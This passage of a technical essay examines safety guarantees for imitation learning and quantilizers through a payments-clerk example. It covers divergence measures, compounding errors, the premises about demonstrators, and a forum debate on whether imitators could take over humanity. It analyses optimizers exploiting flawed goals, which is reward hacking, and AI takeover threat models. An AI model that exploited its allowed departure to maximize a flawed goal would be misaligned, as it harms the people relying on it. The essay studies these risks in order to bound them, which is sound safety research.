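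A better proof would not remove this problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that for any heavy-tailed distribution, there is another with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. The paper states the result for rewards, but it applies equally to costs. The construction picks a threshold $t$ and scales up the probability of values above it until they have total probability $c/t$. The mean then rises by at least about $c$. The divergence is roughly $(c/t)\ln(1/P)$, where $P$ is the original probability of exceeding $t$. With a heavy tail, $\ln(1/P)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero as $t$ rises.

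For example, suppose the clerk loses more than £$x$ with probability $1/x^3$, for every $x$ above 1. The clerk's expected loss is then £1.50. Three imitators scale up only the extreme losses.

| Losses above | Clerk's probability | Imitator's probability | Added expected loss | KL(imitator‖human) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | $10^{-18}$ | $10^{-4}$ | £150 | 0.003 | $10^{10}$ |
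| £1 billion | $10^{-27}$ | $10^{-6}$ | £1,500 | 0.00005 | $10^{15}$ |
| £1 trillion | $10^{-36}$ | $10^{-8}$ | £15,000 | 0.0000006 | $10^{20}$ |

From each row to the next, the imitator gets worse and its KL divergence gets smaller, while its chi-squared divergence rises steeply. The clerk's losses have a standard deviation of about £0.87, so an imitator with a chi-squared divergence of at most 1 has an expected loss of at most £2.37. If the clerk's probability were $1/x^{1.5}$ instead, the variance would be infinite, and a cap on chi-squared divergence would no longer limit the expected loss. Of the measures considered here, only the likelihood-ratio cap would still limit it.

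Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist but don't prove that training finds them. They think an optimizer with a fixed KL penalty would more likely raise both its reward and its divergence. They also tested whether the scores of two language reward models (networks trained to predict which responses people prefer) have heavy tails. The scores of random samples mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for high-scoring text and found little worth exploiting. Using the best text they found in 1% of responses would raise the divergence by about 13 nats and the average score by only about 0.02.

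These tests are reassuring about the two reward models, but they don't measure the actual losses a person's actions cause. Kwa and colleagues note that financial returns are heavy-tailed. Bounding the reward avoids the problem for the stated goal, but they warn that a trading system with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses. For the clerk, the actual losses must be capped, for instance by a bank limit on the size of any transfer.

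### The case for chi-squared

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for replacing KL with chi-squared when an agent optimizes a flawed goal. They assume that the stated reward and the true one have a correlation of $r$ over the situations and actions of a base policy. Let $g$ be the agent's gain in stated reward over the base policy. Measure both gains in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

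$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\Big(g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The divergence here compares *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If the right-hand side is positive, the agent does better than the base policy on the true reward, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that some policy makes it positive.

Their intuition is that as an action becomes more typical of the agent than of the base policy, the KL penalty on it grows in proportion to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, while the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially in that logarithm. In their language-model experiment, KL-penalised training could still lead to nonsensical text.

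The experiments compared chi-squared and KL penalties in traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a language-model task and a small grid world. The best chi-squared version had the higher median true reward in every setting except pandemic policy, where KL had the higher median. Each method had five training runs, and in the language and pandemic tasks the difference between the medians was smaller than the spread among the KL runs. In insulin dosing, the choice between penalizing action probabilities and penalizing occupancy measures mattered more than the choice between chi-squared and KL. Both methods did substantially better than the base policy with penalties on occupancy measures, but slightly worse with penalties on action probabilities alone, because small changes in dose can move a patient's glucose far from the healthy range.

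Two later papers sharpen the theory. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst true reward compatible with the correlation and obtain

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

With $r=0.8$, $g=1$ and a chi-squared divergence of 1.25, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.41 to 0.50 standard deviations. At a divergence of 5, both bounds are negative, so the agent may be worse than the base policy. The correlation does not constrain the true reward where the base policy never goes, and both theorems exclude agents that go there. Liu and colleagues' training method had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' across their experiments. This is encouraging but partly expected, since Liu and colleagues trained for worst-case returns.

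*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves the general form of the pattern in the clerk's table. Under a fixed limit on chi-squared, an action's small probability $\delta$ can rise to the order of $\sqrt\delta$. Under a fixed limit on KL with the new policy first, it can rise to the order of $1/\ln(1/\delta)$. In Russo's example, a policy takes two actions 49% of the time each and a third 2% of the time. Moving entirely to one of the common actions gives a chi-squared of 1.04 and a KL of 0.71 nats. Moving entirely to the rare one gives 49 and 3.9 nats. Chi-squared therefore stays fairly small when an agent settles on one thing the human often does.

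Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, reach a similar conclusion about learning from a fixed set of human preferences. They show that KL regularization is too weak to prevent overfitting in this setting, and that a one-line change to a standard training method introduces chi-squared regularization and gives provable guarantees.

### What an optimizer does with its allowance

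An optimizer departs from the human in ways that favor its goal, so the worst cases above matter more than they would if its errors were random, since random errors seldom cause disasters. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent maximizes a goal subject to a limit on total variation distance from a base policy, it raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the goal. This holds even if the base policy is a perfect copy of a trustworthy human.

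The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent made some suboptimal action more likely than it is under the base policy. The agent could then move a small part of that extra probability to an optimal plan. Removing it from the suboptimal action brings the agent closer to the base policy by that amount, and adding it to the optimal plan moves the agent away by no more than the same amount. The new policy still satisfies the limit and scores higher, so the original was not the maximizer.

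In the earlier invoice example, the best-scoring action is to send the reserve to a fraudster who promises a £2,000 discount. An agent with a total-variation limit of 0.01 moves 0.01 of probability from actions that earn no discount to sending the fraudster the reserve. This raises the disaster rate from 1 to 10,001 per million, the maximum the limit allows.

Other measures make the agent spread its departures over more of the list. The table shows what happens under each measure if the company raises the average discount from £4.10 to £9.20 using the policy that stays closest to the clerk's.

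| Measure the agent keeps small | Disasters per million |
|---|---|
| Largest likelihood ratio (a quantilizer) | 2 |
| Chi-squared(imitator‖human) | 15 |
| KL(imitator‖human) | 470 |
| KL(human‖imitator) | 2,300 |
| Total variation distance | 2,550 |

All five policies get the same average discount under the same flawed goal. The agent that keeps KL(human‖imitator) small causes nearly as many disasters as the agent with the total-variation limit. Ordinary imitation training reduces this same KL divergence.

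## What must be true of the human demonstrator?

Most of the limits worked out so far start from how often the clerk causes a disaster, such as once per million tasks. That rate has to come from knowledge of the clerk, and different theorems require different knowledge.

### Four versions of the premise

The strongest premise is that the human *never* causes the harm event. Any finite bound on the likelihood ratio, or on KL(imitator‖human), then ensures that the imitator never causes it either, with probability exactly zero. Cohen and colleagues reach this conclusion for their imitator, which defers to the human when its candidate models of the human disagree. As long as the candidates it treats as plausible always include the human's true policy, any event that can happen under the imitator can also happen under the demonstrator, though the reverse may not hold.

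A weaker premise is that the human *rarely* causes the event. The limits based on total variation, Hellinger distance and KL divergence all still apply when the event's probability $p$ is small instead of zero, and so does Cohen and colleagues' theorem on keeping unlikely events unlikely. In that theorem, $p$ is the probability that the event would have happened at any point in the run if the human had acted at every step. For example, a clerk with a one-in-a-million disaster rate per invoice has a 63% chance of at least one disaster in a million invoices. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) also accounts for the whole run by multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step.

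Quantilizer theorems instead assume a *low expected cost*, meaning that the human's average cost is at most the $k$ used earlier. This premise also limits rare disasters, since an average of £1 per invoice allows a £1 million disaster at most once in a million invoices. Knowing that disasters are rare limits the average only if losses have a maximum. The average also excludes actions the human never takes, however harmful they would be. Carey proves that a policy that takes even one such action can lose without limit while the premise remains true.

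The least demanding premise is that the demonstrator avoids particular bad outcomes. In their work on reward-seeking agents, Cohen and colleagues assume that a trusted policy, such as that of randomly sampled humans, took the early actions. They trust these humans only to avoid those outcomes. The payments clerk may be slow, rude and careless with receipts, as long as the reserve is safe. Nobody has to give the imitator a list of the outcomes, since it copies whatever the clerk does, including the rudeness and the carelessness with receipts.

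### How long must a clean record be?

Suppose the clerk has completed $n$ tasks without a disaster. If the true rate is $p$ and the tasks are independent, the probability of such a record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If the true rate were higher than $3/n$, a clean record of this length would occur less than one time in twenty. The table also shows the limit for a quantilizer with $q=0.01$, which can multiply the clerk's rate by 100.

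| Tasks without a disaster | Upper limit for the clerk | Upper limit for the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million |

A clerk who handles 100 invoices a day, 250 days a year, needs 120 years to reach three million. At 99% confidence, the requirement rises to 4.6 million clean tasks. If the record contains a single disaster, even 95% confidence requires about 4.7 million tasks. No finite record can establish that the clerk's disaster rate is zero, but a different kind of evidence can, such as a bank limit that makes the transfer impossible.

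Large training sets can help, because the records used to train the imitator are also evidence of how often the human causes disasters. The guarantee for behaviour cloning by Foster and colleagues needed about 153 million records to bring the added risk down to one disaster per million tasks. If none of those records contained a disaster, we could infer that the clerk's own disaster rate was below about one in 50 million.

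The rule assumes that the company didn't choose the clerk because of the clean record. Suppose 150 equally careless clerks each do enough work to expect five disasters. About one of them will have none, by luck. If the company picks that clerk as its demonstrator, the rule gives an upper limit of three disasters for the same amount of work, though the expected number is five. The rule also assumes that a disaster would appear in the record, but a clerk who leaked the supplier list last month may still have a clean record today.

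### When the demonstrator is a group

The company could get three million records in one year by pooling the work of 120 clerks. The $3/n$ limit then applies to the group's average rate, which may be low even if one clerk is dangerous. If one clerk in a thousand is malicious, there is an 89% chance that a random group of 120 contains none, so the group's clean record would be weak evidence about a larger workforce. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one clerk in a thousand is malicious, the company would need to check about 3,000 clerks and find them all honest, no matter how many invoices each has handled.

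An imitator trained on a group learns a mixture of policies. Let $h_i$ be the policy of person $i$, and let $w_i(x)$ be the probability that person $i$ produced the history $x$. A perfect imitator takes action $a$ with probability

$$\sum_i w_i(x)\,h_i(a\mid x).$$

The weights change as the history grows. For example, suppose one clerk in a thousand is malicious. To steal the reserve, a clerk must first change a supplier's bank details without phoning, and then switch off the notice that would alert the supplier. A malicious clerk takes each step 90% of the time and, after both, always steals the reserve. Honest clerks take each step once in a thousand tasks, for innocent reasons, and never steal. The imitator can't see which kind of clerk wrote the history, so it behaves as follows.

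| History so far | Probability that a malicious clerk wrote it | Probability that the imitator steals the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| Changed the bank details | 47% | 43% |
| Changed the details and switched off the notice | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The system imitates the group perfectly. Over tasks it handles from the beginning, it steals at exactly the group's rate, 810 per million. Problems arise when someone else writes the beginning. Suppose honest clerks hand over their invoices right after the point where they might have changed the bank details. They have changed them in one case in a thousand, and in 43% of those the system goes on to steal the reserve. That makes about 430 thefts per million handovers, none of which the honest clerks would have committed. An attacker who can write both steps into the history can make the system imitate the malicious clerk almost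 every time.

The harm can also be concentrated in a few runs, which an average doesn't show. If the system remembers its earlier tasks, its own past actions become evidence about who it is imitating. Roughly one run in a thousand then settles into acting like the malicious clerk, while the rest stay honest.

When Cohen and Hutter's paper on imitation and extinction appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, Geoffrey Miller objected in the comments that some people and groups want most or all of humanity dead, and that an AI imitating them would be dangerous. Vasco Grilo, who had posted the paper, answered that such groups won't train the most powerful models, and that the leading models seem to imitate most humans. His reply addresses an imitator trained on a malicious group's records, but a model that imitates most humans also learns from the malicious few and can imitate them when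 given the right interaction history.

### The same human in a new job

The theorems compare the imitator with the human acting in the imitator's place. The human must therefore be safe in the situations the imitator will face, which may differ from those in the training records. Suppose the imitator replaces a clerk who pays invoices. If fraudsters learn that software now does the job, they may send thousands of forgeries a night. A clerk who would fall for one forgery in fifty can still have an excellent record in an office that receives few of them, and an exact copy would fall for one in fifty too. Whether the imitator is an exact copy in situations that were rare in training is a separate problem.

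Cohen and colleagues let the human's policy depend on the entire history, so it may change over time. This makes their theorem more general, but the premise must then also hold for the clerk as he would be after ten million invoices, when he is perhaps bored, resentful or open to bribes. Nobody can observe how such a clerk behaves, because processing that many invoices would take 400 years at 25,000 a year.

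A learner can also avoid asking about every new situation by reusing the human's answer to a similar one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* allows the human mentor to be imperfect, but it assumes that the mentor's action for a similar input is almost as good as the one the mentor would take for the actual input. Whether this holds depends heavily on what counts as similar. The clerk may be right to pay one invoice and refuse another that differs only in a single digit of the bank account number.

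### What the human saw

The clerk may also act on information that the records omit. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) studies *hidden confounders*, variables that influence both the actions and the outcome but are missing from the data. In one of the thesis's examples, airline ticket prices and sales both surge during holidays. A system trained on sales data that doesn't record the holidays may infer that higher prices always increase sales.

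An imitator can be unsafe if its demonstrator's safety depends on information missing from the records. Suppose a clerk pays invoices, and one in a thousand is a forgery that looks perfect on paper. The clerk recognizes every forgery from the caller's voice and refuses only those invoices. The records contain only the invoices and the decisions, so nothing in them distinguishes the forgeries from the genuine invoices. An imitator that matches the records perfectly refuses one invoice in a thousand at random. On average, it pays 999 forgeries per million invoices, while the clerk pays none.

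In the records alone, every likelihood ratio between the imitator and the clerk is 1 and every divergence is zero. The theorems are still correct, but they require the two to be close over complete courses of events, which include whether the invoice was forged. The imitator is far from the clerk by that measure, because it pays forged invoices and the clerk never does.

Shao considers an expert who sees some, but not all, of the variables missing from the records, and develops a method with guarantees that infers what it can about those variables from the history. To separate the expert's real responses from misleading correlations, the thesis uses instrumental variables, which affect an action but influence the outcome only through that action. Fuel costs, for example, change ticket prices without changing how many people want to fly. In the clerk's office, such a method could work if forgeries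 left traces in earlier emails, but if the caller's voice is the only clue, the system would need audio of the call.

### Who is acting

The comparison also needs fairness, which means that an action has the same effect whoever takes it. Cohen and colleagues extend this condition to the demonstrator, whose behaviour must not depend on who chose the earlier actions. A clerk would violate it by approving a strange payment because the system has been reliable so far.

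Fairness matters because the probability of a whole course of events includes the world's responses as well as the actions. Write $m(a_t)$ and $h(a_t)$ for the probabilities of the action at step $t$ given everything before it, and $e_m(o_t)$ and $e_h(o_t)$ for the probabilities of the response that follows when the imitator or the human is acting. The likelihood ratio for the whole course is

$$\prod_t\frac{m(a_t)}{h(a_t)}\;\times\;\prod_t\frac{e_m(o_t)}{e_h(o_t)}.$$

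Under fairness, the second product equals 1, so it is enough for the imitator's actions to be close to the demonstrator's. Without fairness, the second product can be any size. Suppose a supervisor checks only the clerk's transfers and stops 99 out of every 100 disasters. A perfect copy of the clerk then causes 100 times as many disasters as the clerk, even though every factor in the first product equals 1.

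An imitator can, however, inherit the effects of deterrence. If fear of prison keeps a clerk from stealing, the clerk's records show no theft, and a system can copy that behaviour without the fear. Deterrence is part of the clerk's policy because it affects what the clerk chooses. The supervisor acts only after that choice, so the company loses this protection if it removes the supervisor.

### Has any human ever taken control of humanity?

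Nobody can run three million trials for the largest harms, so the premise has to rest on history. In an informal argument about extinction, published in *AI Magazine* in 2025, Cohen and Hutter start from the fact that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. They also assume that very few humans who gained it would accept extinction, and that an advanced imitator will probably imitate well. They use the argument to place the burden of proof on anyone who claims that imitators are an extinction risk, and then answer six such claims, most of which involve an agent hidden inside the imitator. They contrast imitators with long-term planning agents, which engineers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human as possible.

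About 100 billion people have lived, and none of them took control of humanity. If each life counts as a trial, the $3/n$ rule puts the rate of takeover below about three in 100 billion lives. Matthew Barnett, who agrees that imitation learning is probably safe, objected in the same forum discussion that nobody has ever had the ability to take control. If people refrained only because they couldn't succeed, history provides no data about what a person with that power would do, and $n$ is zero.

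Grilo replied that few people pursue that much power. He argued that someone with $10 million has little reason to take large risks to reach $10 trillion, that people usually gain power gradually, and that many imitators would hold each other in check. Barnett accepted that a good imitator would probably share the human tendency to value extra wealth less as wealth grows. But he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance, though neither he nor Grilo had data on this.

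Barnett's distinction between ability and desire is important, but a faithful copy also inherits some of the human's inability. The clerk could physically type a program that breaks into every bank on Earth, but he doesn't know how to write one, so the probability that he types it is practically zero. His ignorance is part of his policy, so an imitator close to him in the right sense won't type it either. Cohen and Hutter use this to answer the worry that an imitator might continue a story about an AI that conquers the world. They argue that a human author couldn't write a plan that works in reality, so an imitation of that author wouldn't either.

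Lack of opportunity is different because it is part of the clerk's circumstances. If the company gives the copy control of a thousand accounts, or lets it work a thousand times as fast, the clerk's record no longer describes the copy's situation. Cohen and Hutter's argument is therefore strongest for an imitator with roughly a person's knowledge, access and speed. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* warns that AIs with human-like drives and superhuman capabilities could be dangerous, and no human history covers that combination.

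If an imitator did gain control, the argument would depend on very few humans being willing to accept extinction. Most people certainly wouldn't accept it, but those who would seize control of humanity are not a random sample. If one person in a thousand would seize control and one in a thousand would accept extinction, the share who would do both is one in a million only if the two traits are independent, and it could be as high as one in a thousand. Even a ruler who wanted humanity to survive might be a tyrant, and Grilo agreed that tyranny would be a significant risk if a random human suddenly gained control of everyone.

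## How does the harm limit grow with task length, episodes and copies?

The payments clerk's rate of one disaster per million applies to whole tasks. An imitator usually learns a task one step at a time, and a task can have hundreds of steps. Once trained, it may also do the work of an entire profession. A limit that looks safe for one step or one invoice can become useless when multiplied by the number of steps or invoices, so it matters which limits grow and how fast.

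### How one mistake leads to others

Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes a program that learned to steer a car in a video game from recordings of a person driving. It predicted the person's steering well, even on recordings held back from training, but it soon drove off the road. A small error moved the car away from the middle of the lane. The person had rarely left the middle, so the recordings contained few examples of how to steer back, and the program made a worse error next.

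Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In the situations the human reaches, the imitator chooses differently from the human with probability $\varepsilon$ per step, averaged over the steps. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the imitator's expected total cost can then exceed the human's by as much as $T^2\varepsilon$.

1. Picture the human and the imitator doing the same task side by side, with the world responding identically for as long as they act identically.
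2. Their first disagreement must happen in a situation that the human reached, because until then both have done the same things. Its probability is therefore at most the sum of the error rates at each step, which is $T\varepsilon$.
3. After the disagreement, the imitator may be somewhere the human never went. The error rate $\varepsilon$ says nothing about such places, so every remaining step may cost 1, and the total damage may be as high as $T$.

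Multiplying the probability by the damage gives $T\varepsilon\times T=T^2\varepsilon$.

The bound is nearly as low as it can be. Suppose an invoice has 100 lines, and each line should repeat the tax code on the line above, which is one of two codes. An imitator copies the code above correctly 999 times in 1,000. In a test on the clerk's invoices, where the line above is always right, it gets 0.1 lines per invoice wrong on average. When it fills in the whole invoice itself, it also copies its own mistakes, and the average rises to 4.7 lines. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the formula for this average, taken from an earlier example by Kääriäinen.

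The square of the task length appears in the bound only because every step can add to the total cost. A harm event either happens during a task or doesn't, so its total cost is at most 1, and the third step of the argument multiplies by 1 instead of $T$. The imitator's probability of disaster is therefore at most the clerk's plus $T\varepsilon$. With 20 steps per invoice and one wrong step in 10,000, this bound allows up to 2,000 extra disasters per million invoices.

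### Letting the human correct the imitator

An imitator's mistakes can lead it into situations that the human never encountered while demonstrating. DAgger, introduced by Ross and colleagues, addresses this by having the human show what they would do in those situations.

1. Record the human doing the task and train a policy on the records.
2. Let the policy do the task, while the human notes what they would have done in each situation it reaches.
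3. Add these notes to all the earlier records and train again.
4. Repeat, and keep the policy that performs best on fresh trials.

Bagnell reports that in the driving game, ordinary imitation failed three or four times per lap no matter how much data it had. DAgger soon brought the failures close to zero with the same number of examples from the teacher.

The theory replaces $T^2\varepsilon$ with $uT\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations that the *imitator* reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the expected cost if the human takes over immediately afterwards. To prove this, Ross and colleagues compare a run in which the imitator acts for $t$ steps before the human takes over with one in which it acts for $t-1$ steps. The two runs differ only in who acts at step $t$. The imitator's action is wrong with a probability equal to its error rate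 at that step, and a wrong action adds at most $u$ to the expected cost. Adding up these differences over all $T$ steps gives the difference in expected cost between a run by the imitator and a run by the human, which is therefore at most $uT\varepsilon$.

A driver can usually steer back to the middle of the lane, so $u$ is small and the cost grows in proportion to $T$. If recovery takes the rest of the task, $u$ grows like $T$ and the improvement disappears.

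Once the clerk has sent the reserve to a fraudster, nobody who takes over can recover it, so $u$ is 1 for the harm event and the bound is $T\varepsilon$, the same form as without DAgger. Correction can still lower $\varepsilon$ where it matters, but the theorem gives a tighter form of the bound only for mistakes that somebody can repair. The second step of the method also lets an unfinished policy act, so unless the practice is simulated, the company may lose its reserve during training.

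### When the limit need not grow with length

The bounds above take $\varepsilon$ as given. If the per-step error stayed the same as tasks got longer, the limit on harm would rise. Foster and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, the per-step error from training with the usual loss shrinks fast enough to cancel this rise.

The usual loss adds up $-\ln m(a)$ over the steps of a recorded task, and a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. Lowering the loss therefore raises the probability that the imitator gives to each recorded task as a whole. Statistical theory then treats every task as a single piece of data. After training on $n$ tasks with $N$ candidate policies, one of them exactly right, the squared Hellinger distance between the imitator's and the human's distributions over whole tasks is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

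$$\frac{2\ln(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

The harm limit doesn't depend on whether an invoice takes ten steps or ten thousand. With a million candidates, a million recorded invoices and 99% confidence, the distance $d$ is at most about 37 per million. If the clerk's disaster rate $p$ is one per million invoices, the Hellinger limit on harm, $(\sqrt p+\sqrt d)^2$, allows a copy of the clerk at most 50 disasters per million.

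Older analyses counted the steps on which the imitator chose wrongly. A longer task gives the imitator more chances to err without supplying much more information, since the steps within a task depend on each other. Foster and colleagues avoid this problem by asking whether the imitator and the human differ *anywhere* in a task. If the human always acts the same way in the same situation, the probability that they differ somewhere is the same in the situations the human reaches as in those the imitator reaches. The proof can therefore move from one to the other without adding a factor that grows with the length of the task.

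Two of the result's three conditions are realizability, meaning that some candidate is exactly right, and a fixed range for the total reward or cost of a task. A single harm event satisfies the second condition automatically, but costs that accumulate at every step do not. With accumulating costs, the number of recorded tasks needed grows in proportion to $T$ for a human with fixed habits, and can grow with $T^2$ for one who sometimes acts at random.

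The remaining condition is that the set of candidates must not grow with the length of the task. It typically doesn't if the imitator applies one set of rules at every step, as a language model does. But if each step has its own rule, with a million candidates for each, the limit for the clerk's copy rises to about 320 disasters per million for ten-step invoices and about 28,000 per million for thousand-step invoices.

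In their experiments, Foster and colleagues used a network as the demonstrator and gave the imitator the same network design, so that one of the imitator's candidate policies would match the demonstrator. They scaled the rewards so that longer tasks did not offer more total reward. The imitator's shortfall in reward didn't grow with task length for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game, but it did for a task of closing open brackets in the correct order. This growth also fits the theory, because the demonstrator's network had to become more complex as the bracket sequences got longer.

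Under the same conditions, human correction can't improve the dependence on length for every set of candidates, but it can help in particular cases. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated pattern and the second can repair any mistake made in the first. An imitator that only has records must learn the complicated pattern, while one that can ask for corrections only has to learn the repair.

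Practice without a teacher can also help. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, study a learner that has some demonstrations and can practice in the environment but never sees a reward. It uses the demonstrations to find rewards that would distinguish the expert's behavior from its own, and uses practice to learn how the environment responds. Apart from logarithmic factors, neither the number of demonstrations nor the amount of practice has to grow with task length. The theorem still assumes that the total reward has a fixed range and that the candidate policies include the expert's. It also assumes that the candidate models of the environment include the true one.

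### When no candidate is exactly right

Any set of candidate policies probably omits the clerk's true one, because a network has limited capacity and the clerk may respond to things it can't represent. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that even if some candidate is almost right, ordinary training can settle on a worse one, and that the gap can grow with task length. If the best candidate is at a squared Hellinger distance $d$ from the human over whole tasks of length $T$, training can settle on one at a distance of order $Td$, even with unlimited data.

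An example with two candidates shows why. The clerk never causes a disaster and handles each invoice in 100 steps.

- Candidate A copies the clerk exactly, except on one invoice in a million. On that invoice, it gives each of the clerk's actual choices a probability of only one in a thousand. It can therefore cause at most one disaster per million invoices.
- Candidate B behaves like the clerk on all invoices, except that it causes a disaster in 600 out of every million.

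The loss penalizes A for every step of the invoice it fails on, including the steps after the failure. Its average excess loss is one millionth of $100\times\ln 1{,}000$, or 0.00069. B's excess loss is $-\ln(1-0.0006)$, or 0.00060, however long the task is. Training therefore selects B, though B may cause 600 times as many disasters. If the invoices took only ten steps, A's excess loss would be 0.00007 and training would select A.

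Rohatgi and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Let $W$ be the largest factor by which the human's probability of an action exceeds any candidate's. If the learner trains several policies on separate parts of the data and compares them on the rest, the distance is at most of order $T\ln W$ times $d$, plus terms that vanish with more data. Foster and colleagues found an exception. The limit doesn't grow with task length if the best candidate is close to the human in chi-squared divergence, with the human as the first argument. Candidate A is extremely far from the clerk by that measure, because it gives almost no probability to something the clerk does.

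A different training method could avoid this growth. It compares every candidate with every rival on whole tasks, using a score that can't exceed 1 on any task, however badly a candidate does. Candidate A's single bad invoice then counts once instead of a hundred times. The distance stays within a constant factor of the best possible, but searching over pairs of candidates is impractical for large models.

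Rohatgi and colleagues then ask whether a method that needs less computation could do as well. For sets of candidates with a separate rule at each step, they prove that no method that fits the steps one after another can avoid a factor of order $T$. Their proof uses an example in which the best candidate's distance is only $2^{-T}$, which stays negligible even when multiplied by $T$. Nobody has yet shown that the same result holds when the distance is large enough to matter. They also show, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that for a simple family of models with fixed features, no efficient algorithm can hold the factor to a constant, or even to some slowly growing functions of $T$. If each step in this family has only two options, an efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to about $T/K$ for any fixed number $K$.

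### When actions are continuous

Unlike a clerk who either pays or phones the supplier, a driver has a continuous range of actions and can turn the wheel by any angle. An imitator can come very close to the right angle yet almost never match it exactly. Its probability of choosing differently is then 1 at every step, so the bounds $T\varepsilon$ and $T^2\varepsilon$ give no useful limit on harm. The Hellinger distance from a human with fixed habits is useless for the same reason.

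*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that small distances between the imitator's actions and the human's can grow exponentially with task length, so measuring those distances is not enough. This can happen even when the demonstrator acts smoothly and predictably and the effect of any single disturbance dies away exponentially fast. The result covers simple imitators, whose action is a smooth function of the current state, perhaps with random noise of a fixed kind. Over a task of $T$ steps, such an imitator's error in use can still reach about $1.05^T$ times the best achievable error on the demonstrator's data, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the imitator is. The factor is about 132 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

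The proof uses two machines that the imitator can't distinguish using the records. Each has its own demonstrator, who keeps it steady, but the movements that steady one machine make the other swing more and more widely. Both machines would settle down if nobody touched the controls, but a system that did nothing would imitate the demonstrator poorly. An imitator that tries to copy the demonstrator must risk destabilizing one machine, where small errors would compound.

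Several changes avoid this result. The imitator can commit to a short sequence of actions at a time (*action chunking*), or use a diffusion model, which can produce more complicated random behaviour. In a simulation of the hard case, a diffusion model accumulated much less error than simple imitation, and chunks of four or eight actions reduced it further. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also solve the problem, even for simple imitators. Knowing how the machine responds would solve it in principle. But if the machine itself is unstable, no method that learns only from records can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

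These are the worst systems the researchers could construct, and many real ones behave better. The walking figure in Foster and colleagues' experiments has continuous controls, but its imitator's shortfall didn't grow with task length. Still, for insulin dosing or flying, an imitator's accuracy on the human's records is weak evidence of safety over a long run. Language models and the clerk's copy choose from finite lists, so the exponential result doesn't apply to them directly.

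### Selecting at every step

A quantilizer departs from the human by design and can do so at every step, whereas an imitator's departures may be accidental. With $q=0.1$, a quantilizer can make a single choice up to ten times as likely as it is for the human. These factors multiply across steps, so ten choices in a row can make a course of events up to $10^{10}$ times as likely.

Suppose a theft requires ten steps, and the clerk takes each step one time in ten after taking the earlier ones. The clerk completes the theft once in ten billion tasks. If each step also scores best on the stated goal, the quantilizer takes all ten and steals the reserve every time.

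If the system instead quantilizes once over complete plans at $q=0.1$, the theft happens in at most one in a billion tasks, ten times the clerk's rate. Taylor's theorem applies unchanged as long as each plan is a full policy that states how to respond to whatever the supplier or the bank does.

Choosing once among whole plans is safer, but it selects less. One choice at $q=0.1$ singles out the best tenth of plans, while ten successive choices at $q=0.1$ can single out one course of events in ten billion. A company that chooses step by step can get the same worst-case factor of ten for the whole task by setting $q$ to 0.79 at each of the ten steps, which discards the worst fifth of the options each time. Even that much selection at each step is too much for a system that writes text token by token. Over 1,000 tokens, a quantilizer that discards only the worst tenth of the probability at each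 token has a worst-case factor of more than $10^{45}$.

The factors multiply because harm can depend on a combination of steps, but they don't multiply when each decision causes its own harm and leaves the others unaffected. For example, if the system handles ten unrelated invoices and quantilizes each at $q=0.1$, the expected number of disasters on each invoice is at most ten times the clerk's, so the expected total is also at most ten times the clerk's. Taylor's treatment of repeated games relies on an assumption of this kind, that the costs of different rounds are independent.

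Vanessa Kosoy extended the idea in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) to tasks in which one action changes the situation for the next. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Kosoy assumes that the hidden cost is a sum of penalties, each of which depends only on the state and the action taken there. It is then unnecessary to limit the ratio for whole courses of events. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ during a run. If this number is never more than $c$ times as high for the machine as for the human, then

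$$\sum_{s,a}\mu_m(s,a)\,c(s,a)\;\le\;c\sum_{s,a}\mu_h(s,a)\,c(s,a),$$

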